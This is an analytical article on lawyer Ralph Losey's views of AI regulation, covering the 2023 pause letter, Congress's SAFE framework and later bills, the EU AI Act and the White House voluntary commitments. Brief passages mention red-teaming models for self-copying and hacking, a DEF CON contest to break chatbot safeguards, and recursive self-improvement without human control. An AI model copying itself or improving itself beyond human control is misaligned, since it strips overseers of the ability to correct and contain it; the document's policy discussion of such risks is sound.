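# Ralph Losey on AI regulation: Congress, the EU AI Act, the White House and the courts

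## Who Ralph Losey is and why he rejects both a pause and self-regulation alone

Ralph Losey is a retired Florida lawyer who has written about law and technology on his e-Discovery Team blog since 2006, and about the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) since late 2016. He wants government rules for AI and thinks the industry's promises need outside checking. He also opposes any deliberate slowing of AI research. His fullest articles on regulation date from the summer of 2023, when Congress and the White House were first trying to deal with ChatGPT and its rivals.

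### From electronic evidence to AI

According to the résumé on his blog, Losey finished law school at the University of Florida in 1979 and began practising the next year, mostly in commercial, fraud and insurance cases. From 2006 to 2021 he specialised in e-discovery, the search for and exchange of electronic evidence in a lawsuit. A large case can involve more email than any team of lawyers could read, so Losey used predictive coding, in which lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from the marks and ranks the rest, and the lawyers correct it as they go. At Jackson Lewis, an employment firm of about 900 lawyers, he supervised more than 500 such reviews a year. He also led the technology strategy behind *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* (2012), the case in which a court first approved the use of AI for discovery.

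That experience gave him a model of how law and AI can work together. Under federal procedure, courts are supposed to be just, quick and inexpensive, and these aims conflict. In the e-Discovery Team's *Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2017), Losey wrote that predictive coding had eased the conflict, and he hoped for the same elsewhere in law, provided that experienced people kept control of the machine. His proposals for AI policy often read like a mediator's. The Florida Bar certified him as a mediator of computer disputes in 1991, and he later served as an arbitrator.

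He took up generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in late 2022. He lists 55 articles that he wrote in 2023, and in August of that year he told readers that he was trying to move his practice from e-discovery to AI policy. He retired from legal practice in March 2026 and now works mainly on *Quantum Law*, an online course based on the idea that quantum computing may be the next shock to the legal system after AI.

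Losey (2026) gives his plainest account of how generative AI works in *Five Faces of the Black Box*. Developers give a model a vast amount of data and a single objective, to predict the next piece of information. In training, the model forms hundreds of billions of internal connections that nobody wrote. When it answers, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and draws one. In his example, "Court" gets 85% and "Sandwich" 0.01%. He compares the result to a vine that grows by itself on a lattice supplied by engineers. No one can afterwards inspect the model to find out why it gave a particular answer, so he concludes that people must judge such a system by its results. For a regulator, this means testing behaviour, since there is no code to audit in the ordinary sense. The difficulty is greatest with frontier models, those at or beyond the most capable level of their time.

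### The middle way

Losey launched a second website, AI-Ethics.com, in late 2016. By the following autumn, he wanted it to get the "conflicting camps" in the AI debate talking, help draft basic regulatory principles, and educate the public. He took his method, structured dialogue, from The Sedona Conference, a legal group that had brought it into lawyers' continuing education. In his 2017 posts he criticized both sides. Some business people assumed, wrongly in his view, that government had nothing to contribute, while some would-be regulators wanted to rush to legislate without being informed. He warned that the cost of compliance would double or triple if researchers and policy-makers became adversaries.

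When Losey rewrote the site in August 2023, the camps had become more entrenched. In *AI Ethics Website Updated*, Losey (2023) described optimists who expect AI to cure diseases and abolish drudgery. They mostly oppose regulation, some because they think it is too early to worry. The opposing "doomsday camp" fears dangers ranging from autonomous weapons and rigged markets to an AI with a will of its own. It favours strong regulation, including an immediate stop to new generative AI. Losey proposed a "middle way" in which government and industry work together with help from private citizens, and he called for mediators to break the deadlock.

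The mission statement hardly explains why industry should not regulate itself. Losey (2023) gave a better answer a week earlier in *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI*, an article on the voluntary safety promises of seven AI companies. He pointed out that a customer who types confidential information into an AI product cannot find out whether the seller keeps it confidential, so somebody else has to check. He usually calls this "trust but verify." It is a lawyer's argument, and a strong one, because it holds whether or not superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability) ever arrives.

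Losey's division of the debate into two camps is weaker. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes more factions and sorts them by whether they talk about safety, ethics, integrity, security or economics. Someone who objects to biased policing software may not want research halted, yet Losey's scheme puts that person in the doomsday camp with people who fear extinction. Mediating between the camps would also be difficult in practice, because nobody can sign a settlement for "the optimists" the way a named party to a lawsuit can.

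### The pause letter

The first real test of the middle way came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI training. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The signatories said expressly that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Their other requests included new regulatory authorities, watermarks on AI-made content, certification, and liability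 for harm.

Losey had some reason to sympathise, since in 2017 he had called the institute's Asilomar Principles the most complete set of AI ethics then in existence. He singled out one principle as "very important", which was that research teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. He wrote that moving fast and breaking things might be Silicon Valley's mantra, but bad AI could be catastrophic and there might be no time to fix mistakes.

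Losey (2023), in *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?*, reprinted the letter in full and welcomed the attention to AI ethics, but would not sign. In a reply of two short paragraphs, he said that he did not have enough information, that the action seemed "premature", that GPT-4 was "still a child", and that he would "prefer to err on the side of innovation". He added that he could be wrong. That August, on the rewritten AI-Ethics.com, he went a little further and asked whether anyone could really stop research. He cited a Brookings Institution article on the problems with a moratorium, including possible First Amendment violations.

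By December, Losey was no longer tentative. *Plato and Young Icarus Were Right* (Losey, 2023) opened a series that retold the Greek myth so that Icarus reaches the sun and comes home enlightened. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had used the traditional version in a talk to warn against superintelligence, and Losey called that propaganda. In the "final thought" of Part One, dated December 5, 2023, Losey concedes that AI needs some regulation but says that "regulation should not include an intentional slow down or pause of technological development". He adds that a slowdown is impossible anyway and that most US regulators understand this. A passage from this "final thought" is quoted, without a title, among the responses below his White House article.

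Losey supports that position with three arguments of very unequal strength. The best is that a pause is not feasible, because the world's militaries fear falling behind and will not stop, whatever a laboratory in California does. His second is that civilisation and the environment are already failing, people have not managed to repair them, and only more intelligence will help, hence his new motto, "move fast and fix things". But he never explains how superintelligence would mend the climate, and a six-month delay would postpone the help by only six months. His third is that AI is "just a tool, not a creature", so the idea that it could destroy humanity on purpose or by accident is "laughably absurd". This assumes the point in dispute. The signatories worried that developers could no longer understand, predict or reliably control what they were building, and calling AI a tool does not give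 anyone control of it.

Losey also wrote that "no one disputes" the need for some regulation, though four months earlier he had described a camp that thought industry self-regulation was enough.

The later parts of the series rely on three allies. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist at Google, had declined to sign the letter because he thought a pause would delay progress in medicine, education and renewable energy, and he preferred to address safety problems one at a time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted open development so that the "good guys" would innovate faster than the bad ones. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wanted safety standards like those for aircraft and cars. Huang's comparison is closest to what Losey himself supports, but it is awkward for anyone who wants regulation without delay, because an airliner can't carry passengers until an authority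 has certified it. Such rules delay a product's release but let research continue, which is probably the distinction Losey needs. He did not make it in the series, which ended with *Move Fast and Fix Things Using AI*, posted on his blog on January 3, 2024, and a general appeal for compromise and "practical approaches to government regulation".

### Bottling up AI like nuclear weapons

This seems at odds with the end of his White House article of August 1, 2023, where Losey wrote that AI must ultimately be "regulated, bottled up, on an international basis", as nuclear and biological weapons have been. He wrote of "species extermination scenarios" and said that governments must be made to understand that these are real.

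Losey reasons by analogy with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. He holds that everyone, including the first attacker, would lose an all-out war fought with AI. He says that governments' shared recognition of this danger in the nuclear case made treaties and inspection agencies possible. If they come to see AI the same way, they can make the same kind of agreement.

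The precedents suggest that such a treaty cannot exist without slowing work on the thing it is meant to contain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up building nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear material. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may not develop or stockpile such weapons. That convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after joining it, so the biological half of Losey's analogy is weak evidence that a treaty can contain a dangerous technology. Deterrence on its own restrained the use of nuclear weapons far more than their manufacture, and the superpowers went on building warheads for decades.

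Losey's August and December positions can still be read as consistent, and his older writing supports that reading. His 2017 post had called for regulating AI *weapons* as the world has regulated nuclear ones. The August passage concerns governments that use AI as "an all out, uncontrolled weapon", and in December he wrote "Fear the people, not the tools." On this reading, states should commit not to wage war with AI, under inspection, while laboratories continue all other work at full speed, much as nuclear power stations operate under inspection. Losey evidently saw no conflict, since in December he cited the August article to support his claim that regulators know a slowdown is impossible.

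This reading requires a line between the weapon and the technology, and that line is hard to find with AI. Making a bomb from a power station's fuel requires enriching it much further, and inspectors can watch for that. But a model that finds software flaws for repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. To contain the dangerous ability, inspectors would have to inspect the training of the most capable general models, and developers would have to wait for the inspectors.

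Losey's argument that a pause is infeasible also counts against the treaty he proposes. If military fear makes a six-month pause impossible, it ought to make a permanent arms agreement even harder to reach. Rival governments that would accept inspectors for fear of mutual ruin might also accept a pause. Losey's own evidence suggests that the treaty would be the harder of the two. In the same conclusion he quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a leader who believes that thinks the contest can be won. Losey could reply that a treaty is reciprocal and can take years to negotiate, whereas the letter called for immediate action. That is fair, but it would show only that a pause is not possible yet.

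Losey was right that nobody could simply call a halt to AI development in 2023, but his stronger claim, that governments could not learn to control its speed, has aged less well. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted it in his newsletter Import AI. The signatories would hardly ask for tools that already existed, but they think governments might learn to control the pace.

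### His view of the danger in 2025 and 2026

Losey wrote more about the dangers of AI in 2025. Between April and July he published five articles with danger, risk or peril in the title, including a visual guide to the "top 22 dangers of AI". On May 19 he discussed a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about "black box AI that no one understands", in a piece he also posted on AI-Ethics.com. A month later he wrote about *Genesis*, the last book of Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in an article whose title included the phrase "hope, and the human spirit". None of the six titles mentions a law or a treaty. The remedy he sets out most fully, in his black-box article of March 2026, is a professional duty for lawyers, who must check the output of the AI they use.

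He was also less sure how long people would stay in charge. At the end of December, Losey (2025), in *2025 Year in Review*, maintained that humans are "still way smarter" than AI systems and can keep control, but then asked, "But for how long?" Two months later, Losey (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, responded to a viral essay by Matt Shumer on the speed of AI progress. He agreed with Shumer that something big was under way, and opened the piece with the line "Acceleration without control is dangerous", adding that acceleration with judgment is transformative. In his Icarus series, he had asked for speed with far fewer conditions. In April, Losey (2026), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, called the question of job losses to AI "no longer speculative" and noted OpenAI's warning that the transition to superintelligence had already begun.

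In the autumn of 2026, Losey concluded that AI had reached superintelligence in one field, mathematics. He wrote a three-part series, also carried by the e-discovery organisation EDRM, whose title includes the words "evidence that AI has attained superintelligence". Part One is about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. In September, as Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, at one point directing 10,000 sub-agents, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A dispute with Buckmaster broke out over how the company had arrived at its approach. Part Two starts from OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6 and examines the gap between producing a proof and understanding it. Part Three covers what people still do better than AI and what lawyers can learn from that.

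According to its published summaries, the series will offer lessons for law and society, but the summaries don't mention regulation, a pause or a treaty. The series is still relevant to his older case. In 2023 Losey wanted superintelligence quickly and laughed at those who feared it. At the end of 2025 he still thought people were far smarter than the machines. Less than a year later he had made an exception for mathematics, which answered the "how long?" of his year-end review for that one subject.

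## Legislation: the SAFE framework in Congress and the EU AI Act

In a speech on June 21, 2023, Senator Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that Congress should both regulate and promote AI. His outline, which he named the SAFE Innovation Framework, resembled Losey's middle way. Losey (2023), in *Seeds of U.S. Regulation of AI*, called it "a good start" and praised its link between innovation and regulation. The article, dated July 16 on AI-Ethics.com, has "the Proposed SAFE Innovation Act" in its title, but Schumer had not written a bill. His outline set goals for Congress but did not settle what companies would have to do or who would penalize violations.

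### Schumer's five points

SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and "explain", and Schumer added innovation as a fifth point. Security meant protecting the country from adversaries who use AI and protecting workers whose jobs it threatens. Schumer grouped misinformation, bias, copyright and liability under accountability. Foundations meant that AI systems should align with democratic values, that elections needed protection, and that the Chinese government should not write the rules. "Explain" covered what developers must tell the government and what the public needs to know about a system, its data or its content. Innovation meant supporting American AI, including work to make it secure and transparent.

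Schumer also wanted companies to find ways to show users how an algorithm reached a particular answer, without giving up their intellectual property. That may be the hardest demand in the speech to meet. Losey's later account of AI as a black box implies that developers cannot meet it for generative AI, though he did not raise this objection in 2023.

Schumer planned a series of "AI insight forums" to turn the goals into bills. Developers, executives, scientists, advocates, workers and national-security experts would advise senators there. Losey wanted the forums to start immediately. He also observed that inviting "experts" meant inviting "the politically well-connected or famous", and that he was neither.

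Losey had two criticisms. He thought Schumer gave education too little emphasis, and he wanted the government to ensure free, unbiased education for all, including retraining and AI tutoring. He also wanted the new wealth to be divided more fairly than the wealth from the internet and globalisation had been. He cited a McKinsey forecast that generative AI would add $4.4 trillion a year to the economy, the top of a range that began at $2.6 trillion. Sharing the wealth is much the larger demand, but Losey did not propose a tax, a fund or any other way to do it.

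### "We were wrong"

Losey based his case for acting at once on his own mistake in the 1990s, when he, like most online lawyers, thought that existing law would be adequate for the internet and that users could regulate themselves. He was one of the first lawyers online, and he got the Florida Bar to change its rules after it challenged his website as an unapproved television advertisement. In 1996 he wrote the law chapter of a best-selling internet guide, in which he assured readers that they had legal rights in cyberspace "just like anywhere else". His main warning was about computer viruses.

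"We were wrong," Losey wrote in 2023. He said commercial operators had taken over the internet and tricked billions of people into giving up their privacy for "cheap thrills". He expected worse from AI because criminals, terrorists and hostile governments already understand its power, whereas few people in the 1990s saw what the internet could do.

Lawyers rarely admit this in print, and the admission makes Losey's argument more persuasive. But Congress legislated early, so his description of the early internet as "completely unregulated" is only partly right. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for what their users post, and a 1998 copyright law gave them similar protection if they take down infringing material on request. Both laws helped the commercial internet grow. The biggest gap was privacy, for which Congress has never passed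 a general law. Early action would have helped only if Congress had picked the right problem, and by Losey's account few people then knew what that was.

### The exchange with Ted Lieu

Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a background in computer science, had roughly this worry. On June 20, 2023, the day before Schumer's speech, he told MSNBC that AI was moving so quickly that he was not sure lawmakers "would know what we're regulating". Some harms might never happen, and unforeseen ones might appear. Lieu still wanted to act, and was sponsoring a bill for a national commission to study AI and recommend rules.

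Losey, who otherwise admired Lieu, called this "dangerous procrastination". He wrote that the technology would not slow down so that Congress could study it at leisure, and that people were already misusing it. If the law turned out badly, he argued, Congress could always revise or add to it.

The two men's positions were closer than that sounds. Losey's immediate request was for Congress to convene Schumer's forums, which were also a way of studying AI. He differed mainly in expecting legislation to follow quickly. His weakest claim is that Congress can easily revise a law. A hasty AI law could prove as durable as Section 230, which is thirty years old. Politicians of both parties dislike Section 230, but Congress has narrowed it substantially only once, in 2018, to deal with sex trafficking.

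### What became of SAFE

Schumer held nine forums between September and December 2023. The following May, he and three other senators published a "roadmap" in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation and left the lawmaking to the Senate's committees. Democrats lost the Senate that November, and SAFE never became law.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the framework's failure on Schumer's decision to do much of the work in private. They had supported his call for bipartisan legislation in June 2023 but objected to off-the-record meetings for senators. Losey had also noticed that the process was exclusive but backed the plan anyway. Secrecy probably explains only part of the failure. The five points included something for artists, workers, AI companies and the Pentagon, and a bill would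 have had to disappoint some of them.

Congress has done better with narrow problems. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. That somewhat supports Lieu's argument, since by then legislators could see the harm and define it.

### The Great American AI Act and its successors

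By 2026, legislators had a far better idea of what they wanted to regulate. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text published for comment before anyone introduces it as a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far. Developers of frontier models would have to publish how they evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents such as the theft of a model. Independent auditors would check whether their precautions were adequate. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. The draft also has a section on preparing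 schoolteachers and pupils for AI, which addresses a small part of Losey's complaint about education.

In return, the draft would preempt some state law, meaning that federal law would displace it. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thinks courts would read this broadly. It would probably void the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also block any new state laws of this kind passed from 2027 through 2029. He therefore considers the draft harmful on balance as written, but he wants Congress to pass a version with narrower preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group also complained that the draft did too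 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Bullock's objection applies directly to Losey's reply to Lieu. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal statute that bars them from doing so could lock in the ideas of 2026 indefinitely. Losey's "revise later" approach works best if states can keep legislating while Congress decides.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Saxena (2026) reported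 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Another bipartisan group released an outline for AI safety legislation in November. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Schumer will then be majority leader again. Democrats won back the Senate in November 2026, and *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) describes how Senator Chris Van Hollen ran against him on a promise of mandatory safeguards and liability for AI companies. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained in a letter to both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive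 self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. Schumer won the race against Van Hollen, who had also wanted to change the filibuster, the practice that lets a minority block most bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold 56 seats at most, so they will need Republican votes. They will also face "stiff opposition" from the Trump administration, according to *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026).

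Losey's argument is stronger than Lieu's on the main point. More than three years after their exchange, Congress had still passed no general AI law, and the harm from waiting became obvious in June 2026. The Commerce Department, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from one of them, Fable 5. As Bullock explains, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, under powers that nobody had designed for AI and with no due process for the company. A statute could have provided a procedure for restricting the model.

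Still, a law drafted in 2023 might not have provided the right one. Trahan backed the 2026 draft because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity, and the drafters copied some of the transparency rules almost word for word from a 2025 California law. Lieu has moved on too. He sits on the House Democrats' AI panel, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission has said that the Great American AI Act "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and nobody there seems to be asking for more time to find out what to regulate.

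### The EU AI Act

Losey wanted American rules partly to forestall European ones. He wrote in 2023 that if the United States gave up its lead, the EU would step in, or worse, China. He admired the EU in many ways, but wrote that it "seems likely to over-regulate, make everything a bureaucratic mess and stifle innovation". He also said that many people thought the EU was moving too fast. He was judging a draft both times, since the EU did not adopt the final Act until 2024.

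He has written little about the Act since then. As of April 2026, none of the titles in his own list of writings named it, though in October 2024 he wrote about the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Navigating AI’s Twin Perils* (Losey, 2025), an article about a new job, the AI risk-mitigation officer, includes a few paragraphs on the Act. Losey calls the Act "stringent" and summarises its four levels of risk.

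The highest level is unacceptable risk, which covers uses the Act bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, which include AI for hiring, exams, credit, policing and courts, are legal but heavily regulated. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency rules, such as a requirement that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, is minimal risk and almost unregulated. Losey's summary overstates the requirements for the two middle levels. He mentions external audits for both, but the Act lets most providers of high-risk software assess their own systems, and it doesn't require audits of ordinary chatbots.

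General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules, because nobody can say in advance what customers will use them for. Legislators added these rules while negotiating the Commission's 2021 proposal, as generative AI became popular. A provider must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

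The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk rules were due to apply the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to postpone the rules to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

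### A judge's research tool and a law firm's review tool

The Act treats two kinds of legal software very differently. This comparison is based on the Act's text and is not Losey's. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case.

If a company sold judges an assistant that reads briefs, finds precedents and suggests how they apply, the EU AI Act would require the company to manage the product's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The company would also have to test the tool's accuracy and security before declaring that it complies. The court would have to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs. The Act exempts tools that perform only a narrow procedural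 or preparatory task, so a program that only sorts incoming filings would probably be exempt.

A law firm might use predictive coding, Losey's old speciality, to find relevant emails for a lawsuit. A vendor's post relayed in eDiscovery Today's *Classifying Your eDiscovery Workflows for EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of AI extends well beyond generative tools. The definition almost certainly covers predictive coding software. But the firm's review tool is normally minimal risk, even if the underlying technology resembles the judge's, because the firm is not a court and does not act for one.

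The two are treated differently for a good reason, one close to Losey's own "trust but verify". The other side can complain to the judge if a firm's software misses an important email, but a losing party may never find out that the judge's software misread a precedent.

But the boundary depends on how the software is used. An employer that used the same review software to evaluate its staff's behaviour from their messages could fall under the Annex III entry for employment. A firm that adapted a vendor's tool for a high-risk purpose could take on the vendor's duties. For this reason, according to eDiscovery Today's *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026), two organisations with the same tool can have very different obligations. The entry on courts also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so an arbitrator, as Losey used to be, could be using a high-risk system in Europe while the lawyers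 in the case are not.

### Has Europe over-regulated?

Losey's forecast of a "bureaucratic mess" has largely come true. The EU wrote detailed duties for high-risk systems, then had to postpone them because the standards were late. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who reviewed EU competitiveness for the Commission, called in 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Civil-society groups replied that a delay would leave people unprotected in areas such as hiring and policing, where mistakes do the most damage. Their concern is reasonable, but the duties would have been hard to meet without standards.

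It is much less clear whether the Act has stifled innovation. Its heaviest rules do not yet apply, though companies may have held back in anticipation. Europe was also behind in frontier AI before the Act existed, and in his report Draghi blamed scarce capital and a fragmented market as well as regulation. Defenders can also argue that most software falls into the minimal-risk group and that one European law is easier to follow than 27 national ones.

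When the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, Losey warned that it "could stifle chatbot development" and that companies might withdraw from the EU "rather than kill their own models to comply". He thought the code applied only to American companies and one Chinese one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed it within weeks. Meta refused to sign but kept doing business in Europe. Leaving the EU would not have freed these companies from such rules for long, since California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

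By then, Losey's emphasis had changed. In 2023 he had warned that hustlers would take over if governments did nothing. Two years later he still thought reasonable regulation could help innovation, but he also wrote that "overregulation has become the new gravity" and that it "must end". He repeated his argument that military rivalry rules out a slowdown, this time naming the United States and China. Congress had still not passed the law he had called for in 2023.

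## The White House: company commitments, licensing and executive orders

While senators were still planning their forums, the White House asked AI companies for commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight on July 21, 2023. Eleven days later, Losey published a commentary on the full list. He described it as "an agreement to try to reach an agreement" and thought it would serve as a blueprint for binding law.

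### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the companies' promises under safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies promised to red-team their models for major public releases, which means testing them by trying to make them fail or cause harm. Outside experts and the companies' own staff would check whether a model could help with biological weapons, hack, show bias or copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments.

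Losey mainly comments that both promises will create jobs for testers, researchers and the people who run the forums where companies share information. He says much the same about six of the eight commitments. This is a fair answer to people who see AI only as a destroyer of jobs, but someone has to pay for the jobs that compliance creates. Losey, who had warned about compliance costs in 2017, does not ask whether a start-up could afford them as easily as Google.

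On security, the companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Losey agreed, mainly because he feared theft by China. His longest comment was on the companies' promise to use rewards or contests to encourage outsiders to report flaws. He wanted bigger rewards, so that hackers short of money would "do the right thing", and punishment for those who used a flaw to commit crimes.

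Losey was angriest about plug-ins, the add-on programs from other firms that let a chatbot do things like book a flight or read a file. Many were amateurishly designed and had known flaws that nobody had fixed, which seemed to him "inexcusable neglect". He wanted the large AI companies to police plug-in makers as Apple polices its App Store, and he expected binding law to cover the subject in much more depth. The commitments do not mention plug-ins, so this was his own addition. It was a good one, because a well-tested model can still leak a client's documents through a badly written add-on.

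Under the heading of trust, the companies promised to help users recognise AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Losey suspected some companies would rather gloss over the research on bias, because it could slow sales.

Losey called the labelling promise "a tough one" and wrote that OpenAI had tried watermarking and given it up. But the tool he cited was a classifier, which guessed from the wording whether an AI had written a text. A watermark is a signal that the developer hides in the content when the system makes it, and a matching detector looks for that signal. The commitment also covers only audio and images. For both reasons, OpenAI's failure with text is weak evidence of whether the companies could keep the promise.

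### Which models the promises covered

Losey misread the scope of the commitments. He told readers that they covered GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan, DALL-E 2 and anything more advanced. Commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful" than any then on the market, and the White House named the five models only to mark the level a new model would have to exceed. CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, pointed out within days that this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4.

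The mistake matters for Losey's argument. His best reason for outside checks is that customers cannot find out whether an AI product keeps secrets. In August 2023 those customers were using GPT-4 or weaker models, which the promises of red-teaming and public reporting did not cover.

Losey was more accurate in predicting that other companies would sign, if only to claim that their technology was in the same class. Eight more signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple, whose absence Losey had noticed, signed in July 2024.

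### Public red-teaming at DEF CON

The White House also backed a public test of leading chatbots at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, where anyone willing to queue could try to break their safeguards. EDRM's *DefCon Chronicles* (2023), Losey's first report from the event, describes more than a thousand hackers, including Losey, waiting in line each day. Each participant got 50 minutes at a keyboard.

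In the second report, *DefCon Chronicles*, Losey (2023) wrote that he was surprised to agree with almost everything he quoted from President Biden's speech of July 21, but he thought hackers were paid too little for finding flaws. A Department of Homeland Security programme had paid them about $125,600 in its first year, or little more than $1,000 a flaw. Losey wanted government and industry together to pay at least $125 million a year. He seems to have reached that figure by changing "thousand" to "million", but his reasoning for higher payments is sound, since testers who find nothing earn nothing and criminals will pay for flaws too.

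He also argued that software companies put convenience ahead of security because click-through licences and lax laws have for decades protected them from liability for defects. He hoped the government's "secure by design" proposals would change this, though many hackers at the convention doubted it.

A company can ignore the flaws that a contest finds, and the commitments have a similar gap. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the commitments do not explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find its model dangerous, report this and still release it without breaking the commitments.

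### Showmanship or a first offer

Some critics dismissed the commitments as "meaningless showmanship". Losey, drawing on a lifetime of negotiating as a lawyer, replied that it is good to begin with the easy points and leave the harder ones for later talks, and he saw good faith on both sides. But he noticed the "clever wording" with which the companies promised to keep doing what they said they already did, and he wanted verification now and enforceable law later. The White House called the commitments "only a first step", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

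Losey also looked for early signs of a split among the seven companies. Four of them had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, while Amazon, Inflection and Meta had stayed out. He mistakenly counted five founders and worried that Amazon and Inflection had not joined.

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Inflection, one of the two companies that had worried Losey, scored 37%, by far the lowest of the original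 seven. Amazon, the other, had joined the Forum by then and scored 67%.

The companies did worst on the two security promises. They averaged 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, the promise Losey had pressed hardest, and half of them scored zero. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) They did best on labelling AI-made content, averaging 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound got the points automatically. The eight that do make them still averaged 84%, so the promise Losey called the "tough one" was among the easier ones to satisfy on paper.

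A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because only the one on public reporting required it to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they secure their model weights. A high score doesn't show that the commitments worked either, since the company might have done the same things without them, as Losey suspected from the wording. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, so nobody met Losey's demand for verification.

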